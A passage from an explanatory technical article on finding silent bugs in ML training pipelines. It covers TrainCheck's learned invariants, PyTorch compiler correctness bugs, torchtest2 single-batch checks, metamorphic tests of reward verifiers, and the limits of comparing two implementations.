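TTrace gives both programs the same tokens, so it can't detect a fault in the code that produces those tokens. Wen and colleagues check that code separately. They run every conversation through the framework's data code and compare the resulting tokens and loss mask with those built from the model's official template. The two must match exactly, so the check doesn't need to allow for rounding.

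Tran compared two complete training programs for clinical text at four levels:

1. the loss of the untrained model
2. the weights after loading, parameter by parameter
3. the exact tokens that each program produces from the same record
4. the loss on held-out data throughout training

The order helps with diagnosis, because a mismatch at an early level can explain mismatches at later ones. Once Tran had dealt with the faults, the programs agreed on the untrained model's loss to six decimal places. Over 42 later evaluations, their losses differed by 0.134% on average and by 0.316% at most.

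Tran also argues that neither program was biased, because the difference between them changed sign 12 times in 41 opportunities. But independent random differences would change sign about 20 times. The shortfall may only mean that successive evaluations test nearly the same model, but a small systematic difference remains possible. Tran acknowledges that two different models can have the same average loss, so it is useful to compare other quantities too. The typical size of the gradients, for example, agreed to within 0.1%.

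### Rules learned from healthy runs

Some faults appear only at full scale or after many steps, when running a second implementation alongside the first may take too much compute. Developers can instead check the real run against invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. Jiang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (not the Jiang behind TTrace) built TrainCheck to infer such rules automatically.

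TrainCheck first runs programs known to work, such as official tutorials, and logs their function calls and the state of the model and optimizer. It then looks for relationships of a few general types, such as two tensors always being equal or one function always running before another. A typical rule is that each call to the optimizer's update function must change the weights.

Most rules hold only under certain conditions, so TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule holds from the cases where it fails. If it can't find one, it discards the rule. The rule that would have caught BLOOM's bug starts as the guess that parameters are equal on different GPUs. In the logs, this guess failed 38 times for every time it held, because the software splits most layers across GPUs. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it, but TrainCheck found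 that the parameters matched whenever the software had not marked them as split.

TrainCheck learned this rule from a run on just two GPUs. The copies should be identical, so even a difference of 0.00000001 breaks the rule, and no rounding threshold is needed. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, gradient clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck detected the bug in the third, whereas BLOOM's developers had taken 10 days to notice it.

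The researchers tested several methods on 20 reproduced silent errors.

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient norm | 2 |
| Checks of tensor shapes | 1 |

TrainCheck detected 18 errors, each within one step of the fault first taking effect. The two errors that the monitors caught were extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a program that miscalculated how many steps to run and stopped early, and another that saved the model incorrectly. Both faults were in ordinary variables that TrainCheck doesn't track.

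The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. Rules from a very different program can raise many more false alarms. In one investigation, rules learned from a single tutorial on graph networks produced 100 alarms about a language model that wasn't learning. Of these, 52 pointed to the real fault, an optimizer that held an outdated set of parameters. Another 26 were raised because the language model never called a function that it had no reason to use. The researchers say the irrelevant alarms were quick to dismiss because they fell into obvious groups.

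Six example programs produce about 3,000 rules, far too many to check during training, so the researchers cut them to 100. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although a toy model took 1.6 times as long.

The examples also determine which bugs TrainCheck can find. It detected an average of 91% of the 18 errors with rules from two healthy runs of the same pipeline, and 76% with rules from five randomly chosen tutorials. One of the errors involved a mixture-of-experts model, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model.

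A faulty run can also satisfy a rule. DeepSpeed's optimizer bug discarded most of each batch, but the weights still changed at every step, so the run would have satisfied the rule that an update must change the weights. If the example programs contain a bug, TrainCheck may learn the faulty behaviour as a rule.

### Silent bugs in the compiler

TrainCheck also can't analyse code optimised by PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which turns a model's Python code into faster code for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year were about compiled models that silently gave wrong outputs. Crashes of compiled models were only slightly more common. One of the silent bugs stopped OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training.

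The researchers studied 116 of these bugs in detail. The most common type, 21.6% of them, involved operations that change a tensor in place. Suppose a program defines b as the first row of a, then doubles every number in a. Because b shares memory with a, its values should double too. If the compiler fails to track the shared memory, later code may use the old values of b.

Differential testing can compare a compiled model against the uncompiled original, but it catches a bug only if some test triggers it. Li and colleagues tried five leading tools that generate test programs for compilers, and together the tools detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the benchmark. They found none of the bugs in the stage that converts Python code into a graph of operations. Triggering those bugs often requires a model that does something besides computation, and the tools didn't generate such models.

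Li and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite existing tests to resemble the programs that had triggered past bugs. This exposed 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

### Checks on a single batch

An engineer who is still writing a model may have neither a reference nor a healthy run to learn from. *torchtest2* provides 18 checks that need only the model and one batch of data. They test, for example, whether every part of the input affects the output, whether every trainable weight receives a gradient, and whether the optimizer updates them all. A full set takes about a second for a typical small model.

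The developer, Grzegorz Gwardys, stopped changing torchtest2 and then tested it on 191 models from families he had not used to develop it. It detected 78% of the injected bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that tracked 100 steps of training. The commonly recommended check that a model can memorise a single batch would have caught only 22%. torchtest2 also raised alarms on 14 of the unmodified models, and eight of these alarms were correct. Three models, for instance, ignored the mask that marks tokens as padding, so meaningless filler could change their predictions.

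Real bugs were much harder to reach, because 21 of the 27 were outside the model. These were 15 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection and six of nine silent bugs from Stack Overflow. One Stack Overflow program never reset its running total of the loss, and another calculated accuracy from arrays with mismatched shapes. Gwardys could reproduce five of the remaining six bugs, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

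The tool can therefore detect 78% of the injected bugs but at most 22% of the real ones. However, the real sample is small, and TrainCheck's collection contains many errors in distributed training, which a test of the model alone can't detect.

### Changing the input in a known way

One of torchtest2's checks found a real bug in timm, a popular library of image models. The check replaces the first picture in a batch with a copy of the second and requires the outputs for all the other pictures to stay the same, but they changed when the check was run on the GCViT model.

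GCViT divides each image into windows and gives each window a summary of the whole image. In a batch of two images, the windows were in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code assigned the summaries in the order 1, 2, 1, 2. Some windows therefore received the wrong image's summary, and the model's prediction for one image depended on which others were in the batch. The effect was small enough that the loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed it.

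In a metamorphic test, the engineer makes a known change to the input and checks that the output changes in the expected way or stays the same. The engineer does not need to know the correct output or have a second implementation.

Such tests work well for reward code. For example, if a mathematics verifier accepts the answer 3/4, the engineer can change the answer and rerun the verifier with the same answer key.

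| New answer | Required verdict | Fault that the opposite verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 6/8 | Accept | The verifier compares answers as text |
| 7/4 | Reject | The verifier accepts almost anything |
| 0.751 | Reject | The tolerance is too wide |

The engineer needs both kinds of change, because a verifier that accepts everything would pass the 6/8 test. A script can apply the same changes to thousands of accepted answers, skipping questions that ask for a fraction in lowest terms or an approximate value. These tests can't find errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly lists 3/4, the verifier will give all three required verdicts and still reward a wrong answer.

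Changing only the model's reasoning and checking that the reward stays the same is also a metamorphic test. Wen and colleagues use metamorphic testing to check the code that saves a trained model. They run one training step with the learning rate set to zero, export the model, and require every weight to match the original exactly.

### When both versions are wrong

Two programs that share faulty code will produce matching results. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory both relied on DeepSpeed, which had a bug, and both averaged the loss incorrectly, so a comparison between them could easily have missed both bugs.

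Comparing the same library on a CPU and a GPU has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues used language models to find 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and report that this comparison could not have detected 96% of them. If a function wrongly changes a global setting, for example, it does so on both chips. The comparison can also raise false alarms when a test involves random numbers.

Counting implementations can overstate how much has been tested. Tran called one numerical library from six programming languages, and notes that this tests the arithmetic only once. The extra languages were still useful, because four of the study's 17 faults appeared only with a language that managed memory or threads differently from the first two implementations.

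Even programs that share no code can follow the same wrong instructions. Tran's two programs read their settings from one file, so a badly chosen learning rate in that file would have affected both equally. An older experiment that Tran cites found that programmers who work separately also tend to make similar mistakes. For example, two programmers could easily both take an average of averages by mistake.

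The other obstacle is the time and work that a reference requires. Tran's second program ran on a framework written from scratch, and training both versions one after the other would have taken about 80 hours, even though the model had only 0.6 billion parameters. A newly released model may have no independent version. Wen and colleagues could not judge the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the Hugging Face library, their usual source of reference code, did not yet include the model.

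TTrace reduces computation by running only one step, but its reference has to fit on a single GPU. For larger models, the reference would have to use main memory, which is slower, or a few parallel techniques that engineers already trust. Wen and colleagues run only the first layers of a model, so they can miss faults that depend on its full depth.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematically, without running a reference, that a plan for dividing a model among many devices computes the same thing as the undivided model. The proof covers only the plan, so the code that carries out each operation on the GPU can still contain a bug.
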